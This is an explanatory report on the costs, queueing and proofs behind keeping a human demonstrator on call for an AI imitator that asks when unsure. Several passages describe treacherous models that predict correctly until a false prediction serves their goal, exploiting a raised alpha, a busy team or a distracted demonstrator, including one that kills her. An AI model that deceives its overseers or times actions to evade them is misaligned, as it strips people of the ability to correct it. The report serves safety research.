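# Costs and competitiveness of keeping a human demonstrator on call for an AI imitator

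## The imitator that asks, and the person who must be there to answer

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the imitator) learns to act by copying a person (the demonstrator) who already does the task well. The method suits work that people can do but cannot easily write down as rules, and engineers have used it for driving, helicopter aerobatics and robot arms that follow instructions in ordinary language. It also interests AI safety researchers, because a program that does only what a trusted person would have done should be about as safe as that person.

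That holds only while the copy is good. Some designs therefore keep the demonstrator available and hand them the decision whenever the program cannot tell what they would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents the best-known formal version. Its safety depends as much on a qualified person being reachable and answering in time, with their own judgement, as on the mathematics. Keeping such a person on call costs money and slows things down, and a firm that does so will compete with firms that don't.

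### Learning once, or learning for as long as the program runs

In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, engineers record the situations a demonstrator met and the choices she made, then train a program to predict the choice from the situation. Once the program is in use, its own actions determine what it meets next. *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic et al., 2025) describes a cascade in which one wrong prediction takes a robot into a state that the recordings do not cover, where further mistakes are more likely. For instance, recordings of a careful driver contain few examples of how to get back from the wrong side of the road.

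One remedy keeps the single round of training but lets the program stop. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) start with an expert's recorded choices in one environment and a record of the situations, but not the choices, that the same expert encountered in a new one. Their algorithm picks one policy that fits the recordings and a small set of rival policies that fit them equally well. The program acts as long as all these policies agree and stops at the first disagreement. Their example is a self-driving car, trained only on dry and sunny roads, that pulls over in a blizzard. The guarantee covers what happens up to the stop. The program has no human to ask for help, and the problem doesn't cover what happens to the car after it pulls over.

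The alternative is to keep learning from a live person. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, sorts these methods by who starts the exchange: an algorithm can collect the expert's answers for the states the robot reaches, the robot can request help, or the human can take control. Whether this beats learning from recordings depends partly on how the expert's work is counted. An earlier result showed that live teaching has no general advantage when the work is counted in complete runs of the task. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* proves that live teaching can do better when the work is counted in single decisions and mistakes are easy to recover from. Both measures count the expert's answers but leave out the hours the expert spends waiting for a question.

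Cohen, Hutter and Nanda drop the idea of a training phase that ends. They point out that earlier proofs assume a world that restarts, like that of a driver who gets a new car after every crash, whereas plenty of work can't be restarted. Their example is a sales representative who deals with potential clients by email. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation would anticipate what all the clients might want. An imitator in that job has to learn while its actions have real consequences. Its training never ends, but it gradually shifts from mostly asking questions to mostly acting.

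### What the imitator does at each step

The imitator keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model predicts how she would choose in any situation, and its starting weight reflects how plausible it seemed beforehand. Whenever she makes a choice, the models that gave that choice a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. Only her choices count as evidence, so the imitator never learns from the choices it makes when imitating her.

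A decision then takes three steps:

1. The imitator selects the models with the most weight. The designers set a number in advance that fixes how far down the ranking it goes.
2. For every possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any selected model gives to that action.
3. It acts with those lowest probabilities. Where the models differ, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the missing part is the chance of a query, a moment when the imitator does not act and the demonstrator chooses instead.

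The imitator doesn't query the demonstrator if the selected models all agree, and almost certainly does if they disagree badly. As long as the selected set includes a correct model of the demonstrator, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than she would, so on its own it never takes an action she would never take. Selecting more models from the ranking makes the set more likely to include the correct model, but also leads to more queries.

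Taking the lowest figure is safer than averaging if some candidate models are themselves goal-directed programs, which is the concern of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the online post that announced the work. Such a model might predict the person accurately for a long time, gain weight by doing so, and then give one false prediction when it matters. With an average, a model with enough weight could push an action through. Under the lowest-figure rule, a single model that correctly gives the action a low figure is enough to block it and send the question to a human.

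### The travel agent and her fussy clients

Cohen and his co-authors illustrate this with a story. The demonstrator handles client relations at an expensive travel agency. When one of her three clients needs a restaurant for the evening, she sends the restaurant team four yes-or-no answers about whether it should have plenty of vegetarian options, have a Michelin star, serve unfamiliar local specialties, and be fit for Instagram. The clients like variety, so she does not send the same answers every night. She goes by intuition and could not write down her odds. The clients are very fussy. Each has particular odds in mind and quits once the recommendations make it clear that somebody is using different ones. A client who always insists on a star, for example, quits after the first restaurant without one.

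One client always wants a starred, photogenic restaurant, wants vegetarian options two nights in three, and wants local specialties one night in three. The demonstrator would choose a restaurant with the first two features and neither of the others on about 22% of that client's nights. A thousand steps into one run, the estimates of this probability from the models still in the imitator's selected set ranged from 11% to 44%. The imitator used the lowest estimate, so it made that choice without asking with a probability of 11%. It did the same for every other combination of answers, and with the remaining probability it asked the demonstrator.

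The demonstrator benefits from the arrangement because nearly all her working time is free. Over twenty runs, she had to answer about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or on roughly 4% of the evenings when a client wanted a restaurant, and no client quit.

The story leaves out response times and wages. A query takes up one step whether she answers within a second or after lunch, and the agency pays nothing for the hours between queries. Yet a question can come on any evening, so she can't go on holiday, and she can take other work only if it lets her break off. The timing of the questions matters as well as their number. In reviewing earlier experiments, Cohen and colleagues mention that people often find it more convenient to answer several questions in a row than to answer them scattered over a long period.

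### A design that nobody can run

The travel-agency program had about half a million candidate models, each a list of twelve numbers. The general design ranks models from a vastly larger class, such as all computer programs that run within some time limit, and nobody has built it. Two of its designers returned to it with others in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024). They call the exact algorithm intractable, treat the search for a workable approximation as an open question, and for that reason report no experiments with it. They suggest that a group of neural networks might stand in for the selected models, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless someone has a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

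Readers of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* raised the same difficulty when it first appeared. One argued that with any realistic amount of computing power, a developer would rather run ordinary neural-network training than anything close to exact Bayesian learning. Another expected efficient learning algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, so consulting many at every step would multiply the computation needed for each decision. A defender of the approach proposed training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. The reply was that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike.

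That last objection is the most relevant to the person on call. Networks that share a blind spot will agree when they should differ, and the program will then act without querying the demonstrator, so even an alert demonstrator will have no chance to help.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) prove results about a related design, a learner that can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. This learner pursues a reward rather than trying to match the mentor's choices, but it needs the mentor for much the same reason: some errors cannot be undone.

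### Choosing, approving and watching

Nobody has run the full design, so nobody has studied a demonstrator working in it. The evidence has to come from people in similar jobs, and the differences between those jobs are easy to miss. A demonstrator is given a situation and chooses the action herself, while an approver accepts or rejects a proposed action. A monitor watches a system work and steps in without being asked.

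*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) draws similar lines for software agents that do office tasks. In one example, an agent has to write a report. If the user is in the role of consultant, the agent may ask what the user wants from the report. If the user is in the role of approver, the agent has already picked a format and asks only for confirmation. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The demonstrator resembles the consultant but has more power, because her answer is the action itself rather than advice about it. A monitor in robotics likewise has more power than the observer, since he can take the controls and give them back.

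A person can slide from demonstrator to approver without noticing. According to Luijkx and colleagues, earlier robots that asked for help handed over control, which makes the human a demonstrator. Their robot first shows what it plans to do, and the teacher can accept the plan or replace it. This saves the teacher effort and yields useful data about when the robot is right, but it also makes the teacher an approver whenever a plan looks acceptable. Anyone who built the asking imitator would be similarly tempted to print the program's best guess next to each question.

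Most of the evidence about people concerns approvers and monitors, so it applies only partly to demonstrators. An approver can click "yes" without reading, whereas a demonstrator has to fill in a blank form, though she can do so out of habit, which may be nearly as bad. Studies of missed signals probably overstate her difficulty, because a monitor has to notice the rare event himself, while the query alerts her. But reaction times measured on people who were already watching may understate how long she needs, because she may have been doing something else and has to work out what is going on before her answer is useful. Some of the machine-learning literature involves no human participants. For example, *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), which trains a program to predict when a human supervisor would step in, acknowledges that it includes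 no experiments with real humans.

### What the person costs, and what the system has to match

Five costs come with a demonstrator on call.

- Response latency is the time from a query to a usable answer, including network delay, any queue and the person's own thinking. Gao and colleagues note that the physical world keeps changing while a robot senses and computes, so that a well-chosen target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. A wait for a human makes this worse.
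- Attention lapses. People who monitor for rare signals detect fewer of them as the spell goes on, an effect that psychologists call the vigilance decrement, and someone who has had no question for hours may be slow or careless with the next one.
- Over months or years the person's own choices in similar situations can change, which is demonstrator drift. The formal design tolerates a demonstrator who changes, but only if one of the candidate models already describes the change.
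- Rubber-stamping means approving what a machine proposes without examining it. Feng and colleagues list it among the unsolved problems of the approver's role, and they add that a misaligned agent could use a disengaged user to gain more autonomy step by step.
- Finally there is pressure to remove the person. The query rate, meaning the share of decisions that go to the demonstrator, falls as the imitator learns. The standby cost, meaning what it costs to have a qualified person available whether or not a query arrives, does not fall with it. Each answer therefore becomes more expensive, and the saving from dismissing the demonstrator looks most attractive once she seems to do almost nothing.

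The design's main achievement is that the imitator asks questions less often over time, but this plausibly makes both the lapses and the pressure worse. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that the continuing need for human oversight "may be a significant drawback", though they found the falling rate of questions encouraging.

Whether a developer would accept these costs depends on competitiveness, meaning whether the safer design can match the alternatives in speed, quality and price. How much speed matters depends on the task. One slow answer in a thousand could be intolerable in a moving car but would go unnoticed at the travel agency. The price includes the cost of keeping the human on standby and of running many models where a rival runs one.

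Adding staff does not raise the quality of the imitator's work above that of the staff. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect a purely imitative system to exceed the ability of the people it copies. The 2024 paper by Cohen and colleagues offers a partial way around this limit. It uses the asking imitator to restrain a second program, which pursues a goal but must stay close to what the demonstrator might do. They expect the combination to outperform humans to a decent degree without catastrophe, but concede that it gives up the very best performance. The restraint will also sometimes leave the second program with no permitted action, and it must then ask a human too.

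## Theory: how many questions the proofs allow, and what they assume about the person

How long the demonstrator must stay on call depends on how quickly the imitator's questions become less frequent. There is a proof that the asking imitator's chance of asking a question falls towards zero, but it allows far more questions than the travel-agency simulation produced, and it gives no date after which the demonstrator can leave. The proof also assumes things about the demonstrator that are sometimes false of real people.

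### How the imitator weighs and selects its models

The proofs need a more exact account of how the imitator weighs the candidate models and which ones it selects. The list of models may be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered. Each model starts with a prior weight, and these weights add up to one. The imitator updates them by multiplying each model's prior weight by the probabilities that the model gave to the demonstrator's actual choices, then rescaling the results to add up to one again.

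It then ranks the models and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and every model ranked above it. The designers choose α, a number between zero and one. As before, the imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model gives that action, and the remaining probability, written θ, is the chance that the imitator asks the demonstrator.

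Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. With α = 0.1, the imitator keeps only the top two, because the third would need a weight of at least 0.098, a tenth of the top three's combined weight. With α = 0.01, it keeps all four. It can never keep more than 1/α models.

Safety depends on the correct model staying in that set. Cohen and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that the chance of it ever dropping out is at most α/w, where w is the model's prior weight. Because the demonstrator chooses with the probabilities this model gives, the reciprocal of the model's weight cannot grow on average, however long the run. The reciprocal starts at 1/w, and the model is certain to stay in the set while the reciprocal is below 1/α. The chance that the reciprocal ever rises from 1/w to 1/α is at most the ratio of the two, α/w.

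Designers should therefore set α a few orders of magnitude below w. But w is the weight of a model that nobody has identified, and Cohen and colleagues say they cannot offer general guidance on estimating it.

### A finite total that allows endless questions

Theorem 1, the main result about questions, concerns the cube of θ. Add up θ³ over every step of an endless run, and the expected total is at most

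C = A × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of available actions. The cube reflects how rarely the imitator learns anything. In ordinary prediction, where every observation is evidence, the squared disagreement among the top models has a finite expected sum. The imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it asks, which happens with probability θ, and that brings in one more factor of θ.

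For the cubes of θ, the chance of a question, to have a finite sum, θ must shrink, but it can shrink slowly. Suppose θ is t^(-1/2) at step t, so that it is one in ten at step 100 and one in a thousand at step 1,000,000. The cubes then add up to about 2.6. The expected number of questions is about 2,000 in the first million steps and another 830 in the second million, and the total grows without limit, so an imitator could satisfy the theorem and never stop asking questions.

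The theorem also leaves the timing open, so θ could stay near zero for years and then jump to one for a week. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen presents this as a strength because the questions become "infrequent" but remain "well-timed". A model that makes a single harmful prediction after years of harmless ones triggers a question at that moment. This is good for safety but makes it hard to schedule the demonstrator, and a long period without questions is no evidence that the next one will be unimportant.

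### The ceiling and the simulation

A ceiling on the number of questions follows from Theorem 1 in a few lines. Take the average of θ over T steps. The cube of an average is never larger than the average of the cubes, and the average of the cubes is at most C/T. So the average of θ is at most the cube root of C/T. Multiplying by T gives the expected number of questions, which is at most

C^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

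If a run is eight times as long, the ceiling on questions is four times as high, so the permitted rate of questions falls by half. The paper's abstract describes queries as diminishing rapidly, but the ceiling alone would hardly justify "rapidly".

The travel-agency example shows how loose the upper bound is. The demonstrator has 17 possible actions: sixteen combinations of four yes-or-no answers, plus doing nothing on evenings when no client calls. Each of twelve probabilities can be one third, two thirds or one, which gives 3^12, or 531,441, candidate models. Cohen and colleagues set α at 10^-14. If every model starts with equal weight, the chance of excluding the correct one is at most about five in a billion.

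To get that assurance, the agency must accept an upper bound of about 6 × 10^19 questions for a run of 32,768 steps. The imitator can ask at most once per step, so the agency learns nothing from this bound. The bound would drop below one question per step only after about 2 × 10^50 steps. In the simulation, the demonstrator answered 487 questions, give or take 53.

A rough calculation explains the simulated number much better than the theorem does. With α at 10^-14, a wrong model stays in the set until the evidence against it reaches about 10^14 to one, or between 46 and 47 doublings. If a client wants vegetarian options two nights in three and a wrong model predicts one night in three, each answer from the demonstrator either doubles or halves the odds against that model. Doubling happens twice as often, so the average gain is a third of a doubling per answer, and the imitator needs about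 140 answers to discard the model. For three clients, that makes about 420 answers. The true figure should be somewhat higher, because the questions about each client continue until the slowest of that client's four features is resolved.

In this example, a stricter α adds few questions, since the number of answers grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, while the ceiling grows in proportion to 1/α itself. Once every rival has dropped out, θ is zero and stays there, so the travel agent has no more questions to answer. This happens because the class of models is small, each wrong model is wrong in the same way every evening, and nobody's taste ever changes. The theorem has to cover model classes with none of these properties.

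### Rivals that are wrong only once

The demonstrator may have to answer many questions when many models almost always agree with her. Cohen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one rival model disagrees with her at step 1, another at step 2, and so on, so each answer eliminates only one rival. If a million rivals have about the same weight as the correct model, she may have to answer about a million questions.

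A critic in the forum thread argued that the number of questions grows like 1/w in the worst case, and guessed that w is below 2^(-10^14) for a detailed model of a human being, which would make the number absurdly large. Cohen agreed about the worst case and added that the paper's bound is even worse, because C grows like the fourth power of 1/w when α is set safely below w.

He argued that the early part of learning is nothing like the worst case, because an ordinary answer from a person contradicts at least half of the wrong models that outweigh the correct one. As long as that continues, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The wrong models left after that are goal-directed programs, each of which predicts correctly until the one moment when a false prediction would serve its goal. From then on, the number of questions depends on how much those programs weigh compared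 with the correct model.

Cohen and the critic disagreed about whether the correct model or a treacherous one takes more bits to write down, and by how many. Nobody knows how to measure this difference. A model's prior weight halves with each extra bit in its description. The critic thought that the correct model might easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one, in a description a trillion bits long. That would allow about 10^30 treacherous models for every correct one, far too many to eliminate one by one. Cohen guessed that the treacherous model is longer, since it has to compute the demonstrator's true choice and also determine when to depart from it. The critic replied that part of a program can take more bits to write down than the whole, if the whole contains a clever way of generating the part. They did not settle the question, which determines whether the demonstrator's job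 is finite in any practical sense.

The paper suggests reducing the burden by having the demonstrator make every choice for the first N steps, then using the weights at that point as the prior. Unless most models behave alike during those steps, the correct model starts with a far larger w. This moves much of her work to the beginning, when an employer can schedule it.

Tasks that restart require far fewer answers from the expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) studies tasks with a fixed number of stages. In one of its results, the number of answers needed grows with the cube of the number of stages but only with the logarithm of a measure of the model class's size, and squaring that measure only doubles the logarithm. Recent guarantees of this kind still rely on restarts. *Learning from First Discrepancies with Joint Reset and Pilot Guarantees* (2026), for example, tests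 its candidate policies on independent resets. A firm whose work allows resets can train its program and then stop keeping the expert on call, but a firm whose clients leave for good has only the weaker bounds.

### What the proofs promise about accidents

As long as the imitator keeps the correct model, its probability of taking any action on its own never exceeds the demonstrator's. The total probability of an action can be higher, however, because the demonstrator may also choose it when asked. Suppose all the kept models give some action a probability of 10% but disagree about the other actions, so that θ is 0.3. The imitator takes the action itself 10% of the time. It asks another 30% of the time, and the demonstrator then takes the action in a tenth of those cases, which adds 3 percentage points. The total is 13%, compared with 10% if the demonstrator always acted alone. In general,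 the probability of an action at a given step can be up to 1 + θ times the demonstrator's.

Over a long run these factors compound, and Theorem 5 limits the damage. Let p be the probability that some bad event happens within t steps if the demonstrator does all the work. Leaving aside a correction inside the logarithm's bracket, the probability that the event happens with the imitator in charge, and the correct model never out of the kept set, is at most

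t²C / (log(t²C / 27p))³.

This bound approaches zero as p does, so sufficiently unlikely disasters stay unlikely. Cohen and colleagues care more about this than about average performance. They point out that a rise from one in a billion to 1% should worry people far more than a rise from 1% to 2%, since humans tend to keep devastating events rare.

However, the bound approaches zero extremely slowly as p shrinks. It falls below 100% only when p is smaller than about e^(-Q), where Q is the ceiling on the number of questions. At the travel agency Q is 6 × 10^19, so the theorem is informative only about events that the demonstrator would practically never cause. For example, she never sends a star-loving client to a restaurant without a star, and the imitator won't either. For a mishap that she would cause once in a million evenings, the theorem gives the agency no useful bound.

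The simulation is again much more encouraging, because no client quit in twenty runs. But it included only half a million simple models, none of them treacherous. The proof is too weak to justify relying on the general design for serious work, and the simulation was too easy for its results to generalise to such work.

### Taking the person away

Now suppose that questions have become rare and the operator dismisses the demonstrator. The program still needs something to do with the probability θ.

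Suppose a decision has two possible actions and the imitator has kept two models. One model gives the left-hand action a probability of 0.999 and the right-hand action 0.001, and the other reverses these figures. The lowest probability for each action is 0.001, so the imitator acts alone with total probability 0.002 and asks with probability 0.998.

Without a demonstrator to ask, a programmer might rescale the two remaining figures so that they add up to one, which gives each action a probability of 0.5. If the first model is correct, the demonstrator would have taken the right-hand action once in a thousand times, but the program takes it half the time.

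This can happen even though questions almost never arise. If such a split occurs once in 10,000 decisions and the models agree otherwise, a million decisions include about 100 splits. The right-hand action then occurs about 0.2 times in total with the demonstrator present, counting the small amount that asking adds, and about 50 times without her. Her employer sees a query rate of 0.01% and concludes that she does almost nothing, but she is making nearly all of the choices where a mistake is possible.

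Another patch is to follow the model with the most weight, or an average of the models, but this brings back the danger that the lowest-figure rule is meant to prevent. Doing nothing is fine if it is safe, as it usually would be for restaurant recommendations.

An operator can also phase out the demonstrator without dismissing anyone, by raising α. This shrinks the kept set, and a smaller set disagrees less often, so the demonstrator gets fewer questions. In the forum thread, Cohen considered what a treacherous model could do if α were well chosen. Any false prediction would trigger a question, and the model would lose its weight. One remaining possibility is that the operators "quietly increase alpha after the billionth query". The model loses nothing by predicting the demonstrator correctly until then. Cohen mentioned this in passing while arguing that treacherous models won't cooperate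 to exhaust the demonstrator, but it describes the business risk well. A manager who raised α to save on staff could let such a model make a false prediction without triggering a question.

Another participant in the thread gave an example of what can go wrong when α is too large. In it, there are 10^10 equally plausible models, only one of them correct, and α is 10^-4. The imitator keeps 10,000 models, and the correct one is probably not among them. The incorrect models are all goal-directed programs that behave well until the demonstrator is distracted, then predict an action that kills her. If the correct model is missing, the kept models all agree, so the imitator takes that action without asking. The participant accepted that the problem disappears once α is below 10^-10, because the imitator then keeps every model.

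After the demonstrator dies, the remaining models predict different next actions, so the imitator asks her what to do. The system records her silence as a choice to do nothing. Models that predicted anything else lose weight, and the imitator gradually comes to believe that she had always intended to stop responding. The same could happen if she has merely left the company and the software logs every unanswered question as "no action". The imitator would then learn that she prefers inaction.

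### Would a real person meet the conditions?

Every theorem in the paper assumes that the correct model of the demonstrator is on the list, a condition called realizability. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, because a computational model of a person will always differ from the person in some way. They think the imitator would plausibly still be safe if the closest model on the list were safe, but they leave the proof to others.

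The condition allows the demonstrator to behave differently from day to day, because a model can use the entire history of the job. If she is careless every afternoon from three o'clock, and the history shows the time, a model that accounts for this can match her behavior exactly. The imitator will then learn to be careless after three o'clock as well.

Slower changes can also fit. One model might keep her taste constant while another has it change at step 10,000. Until then the two make the same predictions, so her answers can't distinguish them, and their relative weight stays where the designers set it. If both are in the kept set at step 10,000, they will disagree, and the imitator will ask her. A small α therefore gives some protection against changes in the person, provided that the designers' list includes a model with that change.

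A change that none of the kept models predicts may go unnoticed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if an agent trying to follow a user's preferences asks no questions and ignores feedback on its actions, the timing of a switch in those preferences has no effect on what it does, as long as its inputs look the same. This applies to the asking imitator once it stops asking questions, because it learns only from answers. At the travel agency, the demonstrator could come back from a long holiday with new ideas about restaurants, and the imitator would continue to follow the old ones.

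The theorems that compare whole courses of events, including Theorem 5, need a further condition called fairness. A demonstrator is fair if her choices do not depend on whether she or the imitator chose the earlier actions. An environment is fair if it responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The simulated clients are fair because they judge only the recommendations.

Several ordinary human reactions turn out to be unfair:

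- A demonstrator who becomes rusty because the imitator seldom asks her is unfair, since her choices depend on the record of questions. So is one who becomes tired because it asks her too often.
- A demonstrator who sees the imitator's suggestion next to the question, and leans towards it, is unfair as well. The suggestion depends on what the imitator has learned, and so on when it asked.
- A demonstrator who gets tired at the end of every shift, however many questions came, is fair.

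Theorems 1 and 2 still hold if the demonstrator is unfair, because the models on the list can depend on the record of questions. The imitator will still ask less over time and come to resemble the person who answers, including any rustiness she has developed. But the designers lose the comparison with a world in which she did all the work herself, where she would have stayed in practice. Experiments would have to measure how often people tire, drift or defer to a machine's suggestion, but the mathematics shows which of these habits the proofs allow for.

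Delay also makes the environment unfair. In the formal model, the environment pauses until the demonstrator answers. But suppose that the imitator replies to a client in a second, the demonstrator takes an hour, and clients dislike waiting. The same recommendation then has different effects depending on who chose it. Making the imitator wait an hour before every reply would restore fairness, but it would remove most of the reason for having the imitator. The forum thread includes a related worry that waiting may be unsafe when many such systems might stop and ask at the same time.

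Even if every condition holds, the theorems guarantee only that the imitator will do about as well as the demonstrator. If she would cause a serious accident one year in ten, none of the theorems implies that the imitator would cause them less often.

### A mentor who never changes

Another line of work does not weigh models, so its results help show how much of this is specific to one design. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces one situation after another and can either act or ask a mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding disaster at that step, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these chances. The agent never sees the chances and learns only from the mentor's answers. It can assume that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

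Their opening result is that, in general, an agent whose rate of questions falls to zero is almost certain to end in disaster, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the range of possible situations into many small sections, where an answer in one section gives no information about the next. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the agent never gets an answer in most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the risks accumulate.

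The results are better if the mentor follows one of a sufficiently simple set of policies. However, *Learning from First Discrepancies with Joint Reset and Pilot Guarantees* notes that even when the rule is as simple as "say yes above some cut-off", an adversary can force a mistake every time by always picking the next case between the remaining candidate cut-offs. Plaut and colleagues therefore require either a stricter kind of simplicity or cases that aren't concentrated in this adversarial way. Under either condition, both the rate of questions and the agent's total shortfall against the mentor go to zero as the planned length of the run increases.

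Their agent asks the mentor whenever the situation is too far from any in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. It also asks at random, at a rate fixed in advance, to check which candidate policy fits the mentor best. For a run of a million steps with situations described by a single number, the random rate is one step in ten. Cohen's imitator has no random checks. They might work well with a human mentor, since they would keep the mentor in practice and could reveal a change of mind.

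The proofs don't use that advantage, because the mentor's policy in them is fixed and gives one action for each situation. A person who answers the same question differently in the morning and evening violates this assumption, unless the description of the situation includes the time. This assumption is much stricter than the one in Cohen and colleagues, whose demonstrator may choose at random and take the whole past into account.

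The later paper on irreversible dynamics keeps the fixed mentor and extends the result to agents that also pursue a reward. Its bound on questions is somewhat lower, but both bounds worsen quickly as situations become harder to describe. The table omits all constant factors, so it shows how the bounds grow but can't be used to predict real workloads.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Questions in a million steps, 2024 bound: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | Questions in a million steps, later bound: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
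|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | about 32,000 |
| 10 | about 720,000 | about 530,000 |

The corresponding figure for Cohen's imitator, again without its constant, would be 10,000, but in that case the omitted constant is the problem. If ten numbers describe each situation, the later bound would fall to a query rate of 1% only after about 10^44 steps, and most real situations need more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They attribute this to having to cover the whole space of situations with answers, and expect that starting with recorded examples could help a great deal. They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, since it needs a perfect way of telling familiar situations from unfamiliar ones.

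As with the imitator, the agent can only be as safe as the person it asks. The 2024 paper allows a bad mentor, but its guarantee becomes trivial if the mentor is bound to cause a disaster eventually. Plaut, Zhu and Russell conclude that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the application if no such person exists.

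## Cost models: paying for availability and waiting for an answer

The proofs measure the demonstrator's burden by the questions she answers. In the thread under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen preferred to think about the share of steps on which people would put up with a question in the long run. The employer's costs don't follow either measure, because the employer mostly pays for the hours the demonstrator is on call, and those hours don't decrease when questions become rare.

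### What an idle seat costs

The figures here are illustrative and use round numbers. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 8,736 hours in a 52-week year. After holidays, illness and training, one employee covers perhaps 1,750 of those hours, so the seat needs about five people. At $50 an hour, including overheads, the seat costs about $437,000 a year, or $1,200 a day.

| Questions per day | Standby cost per question | Share of the time spent answering, at one minute each |
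|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.20 | 69% |
| 100 | $12 | 7% |
| 10 | $120 | 0.7% |
| 1 | $1,200 | 0.07% |

If a firm keeps a demonstrator on call around the clock for one question a day, and the answer takes a minute, it pays for 1,439 minutes of waiting, so faster answers would save it almost nothing.

A firm can save money if the work allows. The travel agency needs a demonstrator only when clients are choosing a restaurant, so it could staff a seat for four hours every evening, at about $73,000 a year. If an answer within ten minutes is good enough, it could instead pay her, say, $10 an hour to be reachable at home around the clock, which comes to about $87,000 a year. Ten minutes would be too slow for a moving car. Firms can also save by sharing a demonstrator: a thousand agencies with one question a day each could use the same round-the-clock seat for $1.20 per question.

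### When the demonstrator is worth her wages

A firm should keep the demonstrator as long as the expected loss she averts per question exceeds the standby cost per question. At one question a day, she has to avert an expected loss of $1,200 per question. Preventing a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $2 million accident is enough to justify that, but preventing a bad meal is not.

As questions become rarer, each one costs more, but each may also matter more, because the remaining questions are those on which the imitator's models still disagree. In the earlier case, two models make opposite and nearly certain predictions once in 10,000 decisions. In a year with a million decisions, the demonstrator answers about 100 questions, at about $4,370 each, or $437,000 in total, and prevents about 50 wrong actions. If a wrong action costs $10,000, she saves the firm about $498,000 and is worth keeping.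 If it costs $8,000, she saves about $398,000 and is not. The query rate is 0.01% in both cases, so a manager can't use it alone to decide whether to keep her.

The firm knows what it costs to keep the demonstrator on standby, but it has to guess the loss she prevents, since it never sees what would have happened without her. Rare disasters are the hardest to estimate. If each question carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 billion loss that her answer would prevent, the answer is worth $10,000. If the chance is one in a hundred million, it is worth $100. No firm has records long enough to tell these two chances apart, and a firm that doesn't bear the whole loss will be tempted to use the lower figure.

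Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, derive a rule for a related decision, which is whether to pass one particular case to a team of experts that the firm already employs. The system should pass the case on when

expected cost of letting the machine decide ≥ fee for the review + congestion cost.

The congestion cost is the harm done by making every later case wait longer. One criticism of earlier work on programs that defer to experts is that it gives each question a fixed price. That suits crowdsourcing, where a firm pays by the task, but a fixed team can handle only so many cases an hour, so the real harm in using it is delay.

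With one question a day there is no queue, so the congestion cost is close to zero. A firm that has already decided to pay for the seat should therefore let the imitator ask more often than it needs to, by lowering α or adding random checks. The extra answers use hours the firm has paid for anyway.

When the team is busy, the rule has the opposite effect. Wang and Rachev prove that the best policy in their model leaves more cases to the machine as the backlog grows, which they call congestion shedding. That may be sensible for card fraud, where one more error means one more refund. But it would void the asking imitator's guarantee and give a treacherous model an opportunity to make its one false prediction when the team is busiest.

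### How long a question waits

Telephone companies had to solve a similar staffing problem a century ago, and their standard tool still carries the name of the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang. The Erlang C formula, set out in TU Berlin's *M/M/c, M/M/1/K, and Erlang Models*, gives the chance that a new request finds everybody busy. Requests arrive independently and at random, λ per minute on average, and each of c people can answer μ per minute. The load is a = λ/μ. The share of staff time spent answering is ρ = a/c, which must be below one. Then

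P(wait) = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X), where X = (a^c/c!) / (1 − ρ),

and the mean wait before somebody starts on the request is P(wait) / (cμ − λ).

Suppose an answer takes one minute on average and staff are busy half the time. A person working alone then gets a question every two minutes on average. Half the questions arrive while she is busy, and the mean wait is 60 seconds. Ten people who share ten times as many questions are just as busy, but they are seldom all busy at once. Only 3.6% of questions have to wait, and the mean wait falls to about 0.4 seconds.

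Sharing also removes much of the trade-off between cost and waiting time. The seat that handles 1,000 questions a day costs only $1.20 per question, but a question waits more than two minutes on average before the person in the seat gets to it. Ten such seats sharing 10,000 questions a day have the same cost per question and a mean wait of about four seconds.

Even a large pool needs some spare staff. Slides on call centres from the Technion give an example with 1,599 calls an hour, averaging 3 minutes 45 seconds each. With 100 agents, who are busy 99.9% of the time, the mean wait is almost an hour. One more agent cuts it to about three minutes, and with 105, about five of them spare, it is 23 seconds. Technion's *Economies of Scale* adds that the number of spare staff needs to grow only with the square root of the load to keep the chance of waiting the same. A centre with four times the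 calls would thus need about ten spare agents rather than twenty.

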